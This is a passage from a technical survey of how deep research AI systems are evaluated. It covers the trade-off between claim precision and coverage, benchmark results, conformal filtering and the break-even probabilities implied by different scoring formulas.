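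The absolute numbers are hard to believe. The lists for biographies averaged 11.4 facts, so even the best model covered only about one of them. Precision is also suspiciously low. Using FACTSCORE, Jiang and colleagues measured 54% for a normal Mistral 7B on biographies, against 9.9% for the Mistral model here. The versions and prompts may differ, but a gap this large suggests that the retrieved evidence was thin or the judge very strict. The extraction prompt may also have lowered recall by selecting facts that offer "something unusual about the topic", which a good biography could leave out.

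These problems affect the comparison between important and minor facts less, because it uses the same documents and judge throughout. Jafari and colleagues measured recall on the single most important fact, on the top five, and on the whole list. Models covered a few highly important facts fairly well but covered the full list less reliably. An unweighted score therefore understates how well their answers serve a reader who mainly needs the essentials.

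Recall also depends on how the evaluator picks the top fact. It was often lower when the evaluator used relevance alone, while salience alone gave recall about equal to or slightly higher than the combined score did. The models seem to prioritize the most prominent facts about a topic, which aren't always the ones the question most needs. For example, they might miss a rare side effect that matters to one group of patients.

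*Super Research* (Dong, You and colleagues, 2026) weights facts by their place in an argument. Experts help build a graph that links single facts to intermediate insights, and those insights to overall conclusions. A report gets more credit for covering the higher levels. This weighting suits a strategic analysis better than a question about side effects, where the reader may need one low-level fact.

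### Breadth and depth

Two reports can cover the same share of a list even if one touches on every topic briefly and the other covers two topics fully and ignores the rest. ICAT, published by Samarinas and colleagues in 2025, accounts for topic diversity by measuring, as Jafari and colleagues describe it, coverage of the aspects or subtopics of a question. The drug report would score poorly because its 200 claims all fall under one subtopic. Jafari and colleagues object that an open-ended question often doesn't specify everything relevant, so a list of aspects derived from it can have gaps. A list of subtopics is also too coarse to show which facts are missing within each.

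DRBench Pro, by Huang and colleagues, scores breadth and depth separately. Its developers start from a Wikipedia article and follow links up to three steps away to build a tree of related subjects. Each of the 144 test cases uses ten main branches of such a tree. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a research question broad enough to cover them, and one rubric item per link to check whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. Cases average about 306 items, all hidden from the system being tested.

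Breadth gives the ten branches equal weight, so a report cannot make up for nine empty branches by filling the tenth. Depth gives extra weight to the best-developed chains of links. If a report skips a link in a chain, it gets less credit for anything it covers beyond the gap. The overall score for a case is $\sqrt{B \times D}$, where $B$ is breadth and $D$ is depth. The table shows eight of the 16 setups that Huang and colleagues tested.

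| System | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, with search | 53.09 | 61.91 | 57.04 |
| Grok 4.5, with search | 49.06 | 53.69 | 50.98 |
| OpenAI o3, deep research | 45.77 | 54.32 | 49.45 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, in the researchers' framework | 46.62 | 50.37 | 47.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with search | 43.13 | 53.96 | 47.80 |
| Perplexity Sonar, deep research | 40.00 | 54.08 | 46.06 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.86 | 50.24 | 44.76 |
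| Qwen3.8 Max, with its own search | 31.08 | 44.09 | 36.53 |

Perplexity's deep research system ranks third of the 16 for depth but 11th for breadth. When Qwen3.8 Max works inside the researchers' framework, which fixes the research steps and searches a stored copy of Wikipedia, its breadth score rises by over 15 points and its depth score by only about six. The rubric items also come from that copy, so the fixed steps may not account for all of the gain.

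The separate scores seem to capture qualities that readers notice. Three experts rated 72 reports, and their overall ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.833 with the DRBench Pro score, compared with 0.597 for the plain share of items covered. Each correlation is based on only six reports on one question, so the exact values are uncertain. The items are links between Wikipedia articles, and a sensible answer to a broad question could skip many of them, so the best system's score of 57% doesn't mean that it left out 43% of what a reader needed.

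### When the list is incomplete

The main objection to every measure of coverage is that a person or model has to write the list, and no list for an open question is complete. A report may contain something valuable that the list omits. Some scoring rules ignore such additions, and others count them as errors. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* acknowledges that nuggets are "opinions instead of facts", and notes that model summaries written by different people differed markedly in an earlier summarisation project.

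In DRBench Pro, Huang and colleagues measured this problem by rebuilding the trees, questions and rubrics for ten cases with another model, Kimi K2.6. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and Grok 4.5's fell from 51.3% to 37.6%. Claude still had the highest average, but its lead over Grok halved, and their average ranks became almost equal (1.8 and 1.9). The questions changed along with the rubrics, so the rubrics may not explain the whole drop. Still, a Claude model built the original benchmark, which may account for some of Claude's lead.

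One remedy is to pool the findings of many systems. LiveDRBench checked every claim from every system tested and added the correct ones to the reference answer. Suppose the reference lists 10 films, and a system names eight of them plus two valid films that the list lacks. Its precision and recall are both 0.8. Adding the two films to the reference raises its precision to 1.0 and its recall to 10/12, or 0.83. The recall of another system that named only the original eight falls from 0.8 to 0.67. Pooling can't add what every system missed, though, so a later system that finds a 13th valid film will lose precision until somebody checks it.

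Expert review can catch omissions that systems share. Three people worked on each rubric in ResearchRubrics, one writing it and two reviewing. For DRACO, a second specialist proposed missing items, and a final review sent about 10% of rubrics back to the start. But reviewers may share a blind spot, especially outside their own field. The "experts" in ResearchRubrics had a strong science or engineering background and chose topics familiar to them, but were not necessarily specialists in each subject.

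Evaluators can also change how they treat supported extras. ARGUE leaves a correctly cited sentence out of the precision calculation if it matches no nugget, so the sentence neither raises nor lowers the score. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for research inside companies and unrelated to DRBench Pro, lets a report list up to five more insights than the reference contains. It sets this limit because some systems had reached nearly 100% recall by copying out whole documents, but a report with ten good extra findings would have to drop some. To give extras credit, an evaluator would have to judge their relevance as well as their truth, or publish a count of relevant supported claims beside the coverage score.

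### Amount and coverage compared

A list of what an answer should contain takes separate work that a count of supported claims does not. According to *The Great Nugget Recall*, NIST assessors spent about an hour per question editing an automatic draft, or 2.5 hours writing nuggets from scratch, for answers of only 400 words. A first draft of a DRACO rubric took 45 to 60 minutes, not including the reviews that followed. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per request. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) writes nuggets automatically, but readers then have to ask again which model wrote the list.

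An evaluator can apply the same list to any number of reports, so spending a few hours per question to write one is reasonable for a benchmark that compares 16 systems. But a person with only one question may spend longer writing the list than reading the report.

The two measures also miss different faults:

| What the report does | Count of supported claims | Coverage of a list |
|---|---|---|
| Omits side effects | Misses it | Catches it, if side effects are on the list |
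| Repeats one fact 30 times | May reward it 30 times | Gives credit once |
| Makes a false claim on a topic outside the list | Gives no credit | Usually misses it |
| Invents a figure where the list asks only for "a figure" | Gives no credit | Gives credit |
| Adds a useful finding that the list lacks | Gives credit | Usually gives none |

A longer report has more chances to cover the items on a list, so coverage should rise somewhat with length. But in ResearchRubrics, the correlation between length and score was only about 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini's and OpenAI's systems, so length accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in their scores. On LongFact, Jafari and colleagues similarly found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite covered only 1.8 percentage points more of the reference facts than GPT-4o mini, although it made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini made about 38.

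## How a system can raise one score by lowering the other

A deep research system usually finds more material than it writes up, and its confidence in that material can vary. Suppose a system has collected 100 claims for a report. Forty have a 95% chance of being right, 30 have an 80% chance, and 30 have a 50% chance. The system ranks the claims by confidence and includes those above a chosen cutoff.

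| Claims written | Expected right | Expected wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safest 40 | 38 | 2 | 0.95 |
| The safest 70 | 62 | 8 | 0.89 |
| All 100 | 77 | 23 | 0.77 |

All three rows use the same research and differ only in the cut-off. Moving the cut-off from the bottom row's value to the top row's removes 21 wrong claims and 39 right ones.

Adding a claim lowers a report's expected precision whenever the claim's chance of being right is below the report's current precision. A claim with an 80% chance of being right therefore lowers the expected precision of the 40-claim report, even though the claim is probably right.

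Each correct claim the system omits lowers the amount. Coverage falls only if the omitted claims include something the question called for, but this may happen often. In a report on a drug, for example, a cautious system could keep the chemistry, which is easy to be sure about, and drop a rare side effect that rests on two small studies.

The cut-off raises precision only if the system can tell right claims from wrong ones. If it couldn't, and wrote 40 of the 100 claims at random, about 31 would be right. Precision would stay at 0.77, and the report would leave out about 46 right claims. Real systems fall between this case and a system that could tell perfectly, which would write all 77 right claims and no wrong ones.

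### Conformal factuality

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to set the cut-off for a chosen level of accuracy. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to keep a system's error rate below a limit.

In their version, GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into claims. It then writes five more answers to the same question and scores each claim by how many of them repeat it. People label the claims in a set of calibration answers as correct or not. For each of these answers, the method finds the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are correct. It sorts the cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks the one at position

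$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration answers and $\alpha$ is the error rate that the user will accept. With 30 answers and a target of 90%, that is the 28th. The system then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below this cut-off.

On biographies, filtering out claims raised the share of fully correct answers from about 25% to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. The filtered biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy still describes his career, but omits his date and place of birth and a statement that he was nominated three times for a literary award.

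The guarantee requires the whole answer to be free of errors, which is a much stricter standard than high precision. If errors are independent, a report of 40 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, has an expected precision of 0.95 but only a 13% chance of containing no errors. To be 80% sure of an error-free report, the system could include at most four such claims. Such a guarantee is therefore hard to apply to a report with hundreds of claims. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a version that guarantees a minimum share of correct claims. This seems a better fit, although they found that relaxing the standard gained little on their short answers.

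If a filter removes every claim from an answer, the answer still counts as correct. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering to a high accuracy target often left answers empty or useless. The accuracy guarantee also failed when the new questions differed from the calibration questions, or when the sources included irrelevant material.

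### Filtering after a search

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the method to an agent that searches up to three times before answering. The table shows the effect of moving the cut-off for one model, GPT-6 Luna, on 60 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages.

| Accuracy target | Claims kept | Kept claims that are supported | Answers with any claims left |
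|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87.7% | 100% |
| 80% | 92.6% | 88.6% | 97.7% |
| 90% | 62.3% | 93.3% | 79.6% |
| 92.5% | 49.1% | 95.1% | 67.3% |
| 95% | 23.6% | 97.1% | 36.5% |

The answers in every row are the same before filtering, so filtering alone causes the trade-off shown here. Out of every 100 claims, the strictest setting removes roughly 12 unsupported ones and 65 supported ones. About 98% of the answers at that setting count as fully supported by the conformal standard, but nearly two thirds of them are blank.

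The filter deletes so much content partly because its score is a poor guide to truth. The score measures how closely a claim resembles the passages the agent found, and a false claim on the right topic can resemble them closely. Another reason is the small calibration set. With 30 calibration answers and a target of 95%, the formula picks the highest of the 30 cut-offs, so a single answer with a high-scoring error decides how much the system deletes from every other answer.

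The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-6 Luna labelled its own claims. But the pattern held for another model and two other sets of questions. It also appeared in the same researchers' earlier study, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), where a 95% target left between 4% and 31% of the claims.

Deleting claims from a finished answer can also remove a claim that a later sentence depends on. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead applies the accuracy target while the answer is being written. The resulting answers were more useful than filtered ones, especially when their claims depended on each other.

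### Calibration-aware generation

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a model to apply a cut-off itself, a method they call calibration-aware generation. The model reasons as usual before answering, but marks each step as reliable or unreliable and bases its answer on the reliable ones.

To create the training examples, the researchers checked the claims in each reasoning step with VERISCORE and marked the step reliable if a large enough share of its claims were supported. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer, removing or softening whatever depended on unreliable steps. After training, the model has to judge the reliability of its own steps without a checker. In a second stage, smaller models learned from a larger model trained this way.

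The table gives average precision and recall at K, in percent, over five sets of questions. The two largest models acted as teachers, so they had no second stage.

| Model | Before training | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 75.0 | 64.1 / 68.7 | 65.0 / 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 79.4 | 70.8 / 73.1 | 69.7 / 76.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 79.9 | 72.5 / 78.8 | – |
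| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 / 63.2 | 65.3 / 69.2 | 64.1 / 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 / 67.7 | 70.4 / 79.0 | – |

The Qwen models show the expected trade-off, gaining about 10 points of precision and losing one to six points of recall after the first stage. They may have lost more content than the drop in recall suggests, because their answers became 56% to 63% shorter and recall at K ignores any supported claims above the target. Some of the missing text was presumably wrong or empty, but the scores don't show how much.

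Both scores rose for the Llama models. Deleting claims cannot increase the number of supported ones, so the training must also have changed what these models wrote. Luo and colleagues first had to teach them to reason before answering, which may explain part of the gain.

An experiment showed that the reliability marks work as a cut-off. When the researchers changed "unreliable" marks to "reliable" at random, the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. The researchers also varied the share of a step's claims that had to be supported for the step to count as reliable in training. The combined score was highest when this requirement was about 40% to 50%, and fell when it was looser or stricter.

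### Thirteen systems compared

Commercial research systems rarely reveal how they decide what to leave out, but their reports give some indication. *MiroEval* (2026) compared 13 systems on 100 tasks, 70 with text only and 30 with files such as images or spreadsheets. MiroMind, which produced the study, also develops the MiroThinker research agents, three of which were among the 13 systems.

MiroMind based 65 of the tasks on patterns in requests from people testing its own system, and generated the other 35 from current web trends. An agent running on GPT-5-mini checks the reports much as DeepResearchEval does. It has a fourth label, "conflict", for sources that disagree, but that label appears in the results only for tasks with files. The benchmark also scores the research process and the quality of the writing and analysis.

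The table covers the 70 text-only tasks. Precision is averaged over reports and counts unknowns against the system.

| System | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Claims per report | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3,335 | 170 | 496 | 57 | 83.3% |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 3,746 | 161 | 673 | 65 | 81.1% |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 3,334 | 181 | 670 | 60 | 79.4% |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 3,397 | 246 | 802 | 64 | 76.2% |
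| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 1,706 | 244 | 380 | 33 | 73.1% |
| Manus-1.6-Max | 1,972 | 191 | 459 | 37 | 72.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3,872 | 486 | 921 | 75 | 71.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 4,039 | 526 | 1,068 | 80 | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,838 | 338 | 910 | 58 | 69.8% |
| ChatGLM | 4,096 | 580 | 981 | 81 | 68.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 3,702 | 595 | 1,256 | 79 | 65.4% |
| Doubao | 3,890 | 780 | 1,393 | 87 | 64.9% |
| Grok | 1,924 | 368 | 699 | 43 | 63.7% |

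*MiroEval* describes a trade-off between precision and volume. Gemini and ChatGLM each made over 4,000 correct claims but also more than 500 wrong ones, while OpenAI's system made fewer claims and got a larger share of them right. The five systems that wrote the most all had precision below 72%.

Across all 13 systems, though, the number of claims is only weakly correlated with precision. The correlation, calculated from the table, is −0.22, which could easily be chance in such a small group. It is weak mainly because the systems that wrote the least weren't especially accurate. A system can write a short report because it is careful or because it didn't find much. Grok made about half as many claims per report as Doubao and had slightly lower precision. Manus wrote even less than Grok, yet 7% of its claims were wrong, compared with 4% for OpenAI's system.

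MiroMind concludes that the trade-off is "not inherent" and cites its own systems as proof. MiroThinker-H1 made 411 more right claims than OpenAI's system and nine fewer wrong ones, but it also had 177 more unknowns.

MiroMind has an interest in this result. Its test users inspired many of the tasks, and the checking agent runs on MiroMind's software, so the checker may be better at finding the kind of page that MiroThinker relies on. However, OpenAI's system has the highest precision on the benchmark. When five experts ranked ten of the systems on five tasks, their top three matched the top three by the benchmark's overall score, but this does little to validate the claim counts.

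The conclusion holds without MiroThinker. OpenAI's system made more right claims than Grok's or Claude's, and fewer wrong or unknown ones. Leaving out all three of MiroMind's systems, the correlation is still only −0.28. So one system can beat another on both precision and amount. But comparing systems can't show that any one of them avoids the trade-off when its own cut-off changes.

### A better researcher

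In the example with 100 candidate claims, suppose the system checks the 30 that have a 50% chance of being right, keeps the 15 that turn out to be right, and drops the other 15. The report now has 85 claims, of which 77 are right, for a precision of 0.91. The 70-claim report had only 62 right claims and a precision of 0.89, so checking has increased both the number of right claims and the precision. The system could still raise its precision by moving its cut-off to delete the claims with an 80% chance, but it can now write more at any given precision.

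*MiroEval*'s clearest comparison of this kind is between two of MiroMind's own agents. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes H1 as an extension of MiroThinker-1.7 that checks its intermediate decisions. At the end, H1 compares possible lines of reasoning and chooses the one with the best evidence. H1 made 412 more right claims than MiroThinker-1.7 and 20 fewer wrong ones, with almost the same number of unknowns. The checking probably explains the difference, though the agents may differ in other ways.

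Access to evidence can make a much bigger difference. When Luo and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen3-8B retrieved documents for its biographies, its average $F_1@K$ rose from 39.9 to 84.4. Calibration training without documents only raised it to 49.7. To reach an average of 84.4, precision and recall at K must each average at least 73%. Without documents they were 31% and 65%, so both must have risen if the target K was the same. Such differences in skill and evidence may be why the two scores mostly rise together in DEER.

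### What limits each score

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) separates two of the things that make a researcher better, using Qwen3-4B, a small model that runs on a laptop. For each of 63 recent papers, the model received the title and abstract as a research question and wrote a brief with citations. Each paper's own references, about 18 on average, served as the list of relevant sources.

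Chaganti varied how much of each source the model received, from 400 to 1,500 characters. He also varied whether the model used what its search found in a collection of 1,062 documents or received the relevant papers directly. In the table, faithfulness is the share of cited claims that their sources support.

| Sources | Characters shown of each | Faithfulness | Relevant papers cited |
|---|---|---|---|
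| Found by search | 400 | 0.45 | 40% |
| Found by search | 1,500 | 0.58 | 40% |
| Relevant papers supplied | 400 | 0.37 | 63% |
| Relevant papers supplied | 1,500 | 0.58 | 60% |

Showing the model more text made its citations more faithful but had almost no effect on how many relevant papers it cited. The number of cited claims rose slightly, so the model didn't become more faithful by writing less. Faithfulness also rose when scored by a second automatic judge, which agreed with the first on only 75% of claims.

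Coverage depended mainly on the search, which found 43% of the relevant papers. The model cited more than 90% of those. But even when it was given all the relevant papers, it left out about 40% of them. Better search alone might therefore raise coverage from 40% to about 60%, and raising it further would require a model that cited more of the papers it found.

In a separate test with shorter briefs, Chaganti added a filter that deletes claims their sources don't support. Faithfulness rose from 0.44 to 0.69, but coverage, the share of relevant papers cited, fell from 39% to 27%. Rewriting the unsupported claims, or attaching them to different sources, similarly raised faithfulness and lowered coverage. But showing the same small model more of each source raised faithfulness without lowering coverage.

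The scores are low. Even in the best condition with longer briefs, 42% of cited claims were unsupported. The study also covers only one model on one type of task. A larger model that already reads whole pages would presumably gain less from seeing more text, but its search could still miss relevant sources, as OpenAI's system seems to have done in LiveDRBench.

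## Ways to combine the two scores into one number

Evaluators usually need a single score for each report to rank systems or to train one. Any formula for combining the two scores determines how much accuracy is worth giving up for more content. The common formulas differ widely in this trade-off, and the choice of formula sometimes changes which system ranks first.

### Averages, harmonic means and products

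The simplest composite score is an average. *MiroEval*, the comparison of 13 research systems, averages each system's precision with a score for "synthesis quality". The synthesis score is broader than sufficiency, because an LLM judge awards it for coverage, insight, clarity, following instructions and task-specific expertise. On the text-only tasks, OpenAI's system scored 83.3 for precision and 73.8 for synthesis, averaging 78.6. MiroThinker-H1 came first with 81.1 and 76.7, averaging 78.9. If precision counted for 57% of the total instead of 50%, OpenAI's system would come first.

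An average also lets a very high score on one measure make up for a very low score on the other. The harmonic mean and the product mostly prevent this. The table applies all three to invented reports, using recall at K with a target of 60 supported claims.

| Report | Precision | Recall at 60 | Average | Harmonic mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, which is right | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
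| 400 claims, 60 right | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 60 claims, 30 right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50 claims, 40 right | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

If the two scores are averaged, a report with a single safe claim scores higher than one with 30 correct claims out of 60, and so does a report in which 340 of 400 claims are wrong. Under the other two formulas, both score well below the report with 30 correct claims.

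The harmonic mean is the formula behind $F_1@K$, which Song and colleagues use. The product appears in the study of a small laptop model by Chaganti, who calls it "trustworthy coverage":

$$\text{trustworthy coverage} = \text{faithfulness} \times \text{citation recall}.$$

Citation recall here means the share of relevant papers that the brief cites. A change can count as an improvement under one of the three formulas but not under another. In the next table, the first three columns of figures come from Chaganti's test with short briefs, and the last two are calculated from them.

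| Brief | Faithfulness | Citation recall | Product | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered draft | 0.437 | 0.385 | 0.168 | 0.411 | 0.409 |
| Unsupported claims deleted | 0.689 | 0.267 | 0.184 | 0.478 | 0.385 |
| Relevant papers supplied | 0.289 | 0.565 | 0.163 | 0.427 | 0.382 |

Deleting the unsupported claims clearly raises the average, slightly raises the product and lowers the harmonic mean. Chaganti concludes that no repair of a finished brief beats the unfiltered draft on trustworthy coverage. That conclusion treats the small gains, up to 0.197 for one repair, as no real difference. The product is also almost the same for the unfiltered draft and the brief with the relevant papers supplied, though one has much better-supported claims and the other cites far more of the right papers.

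Chaganti describes trustworthy coverage as rewarding only claims that are both supported and correctly attributed. Multiplying two totals can't guarantee this, because the supported claims could be the ones that cite papers outside the list of relevant papers. About 30% of the papers cited in the unfiltered draft were not on that list.

### A sum multiplied by trust

*LegalCiteTrust*, the benchmark for reports on Chinese law, mixes addition and multiplication:

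$$\text{final score} = (\text{Coverage} + \text{Support}) \times \text{Trust}.$$

Coverage measures how well the report deals with the issues it was asked to discuss. Support measures how much legal authority it provides for them, whether or not it uses that authority correctly. For Trust, a checker scores each citation on whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the claim it is cited for. Trust is the product of these three scores, averaged over all citations. Coverage, Support and Trust each run from 0 to 1, so the final score runs from 0 to 2.

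Multiplying by Trust prevents a system from scoring well by being reliable about very little. Farui, a Chinese legal product, had the highest Trust of the seven systems (0.91) but covered less than half of what it should have. Its final score was 0.38, while the other six scored between 0.89 and 0.98.

The formula has a gap, though, because it sets Trust to 1 when a report cites no laws or cases. A report with GPT-5's Coverage of 0.95, no Support and no citations would score 0.95, which is higher than three of the seven systems tested. *LegalCiteTrust* relies on the separate Support score and on citation counts to identify such a report. But Coverage scores are mostly around 0.9 and Support scores around 0.3, so losing all Support lowers the combined score less than one might expect.

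When a formula multiplies two parts, the total generally rises if one part gains a larger percentage than the other loses. When the researchers gave a Qwen model a tool for finding court cases in addition to one for finding laws, the sum of Coverage and Support rose by 13% and Trust fell by about 7%, so the final score rose from 0.97 to 1.03. A lawyer who has to check every citation might well prefer the version without the case search, but would have to look at Trust separately to see why.

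### Gates

A gate is a condition that an answer must meet to earn any credit. *FACTS Grounding*, a benchmark from Google, tests whether a model's long answer stays within a document that the user supplies. An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a model could do well on such a test by giving short, evasive answers. For example, a model asked to summarise the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy could answer "Wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too", which contains nothing false but is almost useless.

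The benchmark therefore uses LLM judges to decide whether each answer sufficiently addresses the request, and counts those that don't as inaccurate. In the original version, an answer failed only if all three judges rejected it, so only the worst answers failed. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version with two newer judge models and the same basic design.

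FACTS Multimodal, an image benchmark, requires each answer to pass both a coverage test and an accuracy test. Human annotators list the essential facts for each question. An answer passes only if it covers most of them and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge.

| Model | Enough essential facts | No contradiction | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
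| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% |

The combined figure puts GPT-5 close behind the Gemini models, although GPT-5 was more cautious and less complete. A gate can also be harsh, because it can fail an answer for a single error just as it would fail one that was wrong about everything. One answer describing a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white in the corner of the mural, when it was in black below the mural.

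A long research report could hardly ever meet a rule that allows no errors, for the same reason that conformal filtering can't guarantee an error-free report of that length. A gate for long reports needs to allow some errors, for example by requiring a precision of at least 80%.

*HiEviDR-Bench* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of gates. Each of its 2,000 questions comes with a graph that links evidence to intermediate claims, and those claims to a conclusion. A report can earn up to 20 points each for its general quality, the evidence it finds, its citations, its intermediate claims and its answer. It gets no points for citations unless it cites relevant evidence, none for claims unless the citations support them, and none for the answer unless every required claim is supported. A failure at one stage also removes the points for all later stages.

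Between 3.8% and 11.5% of reports passed the final gate, depending on the model. At least 88% of every model's reports therefore scored zero for the answer, even if some of the answers were right. Giving them zero makes sense if an unsupported answer is useless to the reader. But a report can lose as many points for one missing claim as for a wrong conclusion, and the graph may not contain every valid route to the answer.

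### Penalties for wrong claims

Another way to combine the scores is to count the right claims and subtract something for each wrong one. If $S$ of a report's $C$ claims are supported and each of the others costs $\lambda$ points, then

$$\text{score} = S - \lambda\,(C - S).$$

Each error cancels $\lambda$ right claims, so with $\lambda = 3$ it cancels three. ResearchRubrics and DRACO also subtract points, but only for faults named in a rubric, such as dangerous medical advice, and not for every wrong claim.

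Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, come fairly close. Their benchmark takes over 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence, and compares each system's conclusion with the reviewers' own. A fact in the system's conclusion can be supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. Precision is then

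$$\text{share supported} \times (1 - \text{share contradicted}).$$

If the review supports six facts out of ten and doesn't mention the other four, precision is 0.6. If it contradicts those four, precision is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of the reviewers' conclusions that the system covered.

The best system, OpenAI's o3 deep research model, scored 0.337 when the benchmark blocked access to the Cochrane reviews. It may have lost some points for true facts that the review doesn't contain, since these count as unsupported. The labels are also hard to assign. Two medical experts agreed on only 69% of precision labels, compared with 83% of recall labels, and the penalty depends on distinguishing contradicted facts from unsupported ones.

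### Break-even probabilities

One way to compare these formulas is to ask when a system should include a claim it isn't sure about. Adding a claim raises the expected score if its probability of being supported is above the break-even probability. The figures below are calculated for an invented report with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, and a target of $K = 60$. If the system adds one more claim with probability $p$ of being supported, the report will have 51 claims, and the expected number of supported claims will be $40 + p$.

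**Precision alone.** The new precision has to exceed the old:

$$\frac{40+p}{51} > \frac{40}{50} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 40 + p > 40.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.80.$$

**Average of precision and recall at K.** Multiplying both sides by two leaves

$$(40+p)\left(\frac{1}{51}+\frac{1}{60}\right) > 40\left(\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{60}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.43.$$

**Product.** The product is currently $40^2/(50 \times 60)$. It becomes $41^2/(51 \times 60)$ if the new claim is right and $40^2/(51 \times 60)$ if it is wrong. Since $41^2 - 40^2 = 81$, the condition is

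$$\frac{1600 + 81p}{51} > \frac{1600}{50} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.40.$$

**$F_1@K$.** Below the target, the formula simplifies to $2S/(C+K)$, so

$$\frac{2(40+p)}{51+60} > \frac{2 \times 40}{50+60} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.36.$$

**Right claims minus a penalty.** The new claim adds one point if it is right and costs $\lambda$ if it is wrong:

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

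The table also gives the results for a target of 30, which the report has already passed.

| Score | Break-even, K = 60 | Break-even, K = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Right claims minus 3 per error | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Right claims minus 1 per error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| $F_1@K$ | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Raw count of supported claims | 0 | 0 |

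Until a report reaches its target number of supported claims, the average, the product and $F_1@K$ all reward adding some claims that are more likely to be false than true. After that, recall cannot rise, so all three scores depend only on precision. A system optimised for one of these scores would therefore guess freely until it reached the target and then become cautious.

The break-even probability of 0.36 for $F_1@K$ is half the report's current score of 0.73. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved a general version of this rule in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. They studied programs that choose labels for an item, such as subject headings for a medical article. If the program's probabilities are accurate, it achieves its best possible F1 by attaching every label whose probability is at least half of that F1. F1 is never more than 1, so the cut-off is never above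 0.5. Below the target, $F_1@K$ has the same form as their F1 formula, with $K$ in place of the number of labels that really apply.

Under this rule, worse reports gain more from guessing. A report with an $F_1@K$ of 0.9 gains from another claim only if the claim's chance of being right is above 0.45, but for a report with a score of 0.4, a chance of just over 0.2 is enough. Lipton and colleagues also showed that a program that can't tell which labels apply should attach all of them. Similarly, a research system that couldn't tell its right claims from its wrong ones would do best to include everything it had found, at least until it reached $K$. If each error instead subtracts a fixed amount from the score, the cut-off depends only on that amount and not on the quality of the rest of the report.

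These calculations count any supported claim towards sufficiency. If an evaluator uses a list of required facts instead, the threshold for adding a claim depends on whether it is on the list. Suppose the same report covers 10 of the 20 facts on a list. Under the average of precision and coverage, a claim that isn't on the list still needs an 80% chance of being right to be worth adding. A claim that would supply a missing fact needs only a 23% chance, or 16% under the product and 11% under the harmonic mean. Scoring coverage this way discourages doubtful filler but rewards guesses at required facts, even guesses that are probably wrong.

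In practice, $p$ is the chance that the checker will accept the claim, which may be much higher than the chance that the claim is true. GPT-Researcher, the most lenient checker in *DeepFact*'s comparison, accepted nearly all supported claims and about 70% of unsupported ones. A claim with a 20% chance of being true would have had about a 77% chance of being accepted.

The same reasoning applies to the system in the previous section that had collected 100 claims. Each of the last 30 had only a 50% chance of being right. The table shows the approximate expected score for three lengths of report.

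| Score | Safest 40 | Safest 70 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| $F_1@60$ | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| $F_1@100$ | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Right minus ¼ per error | 37.5 | 60 | 71 |
| Right minus 3 per error | 32 | 38 | 8 |
| Right minus 9 per error | 20 | −10 | −130 |

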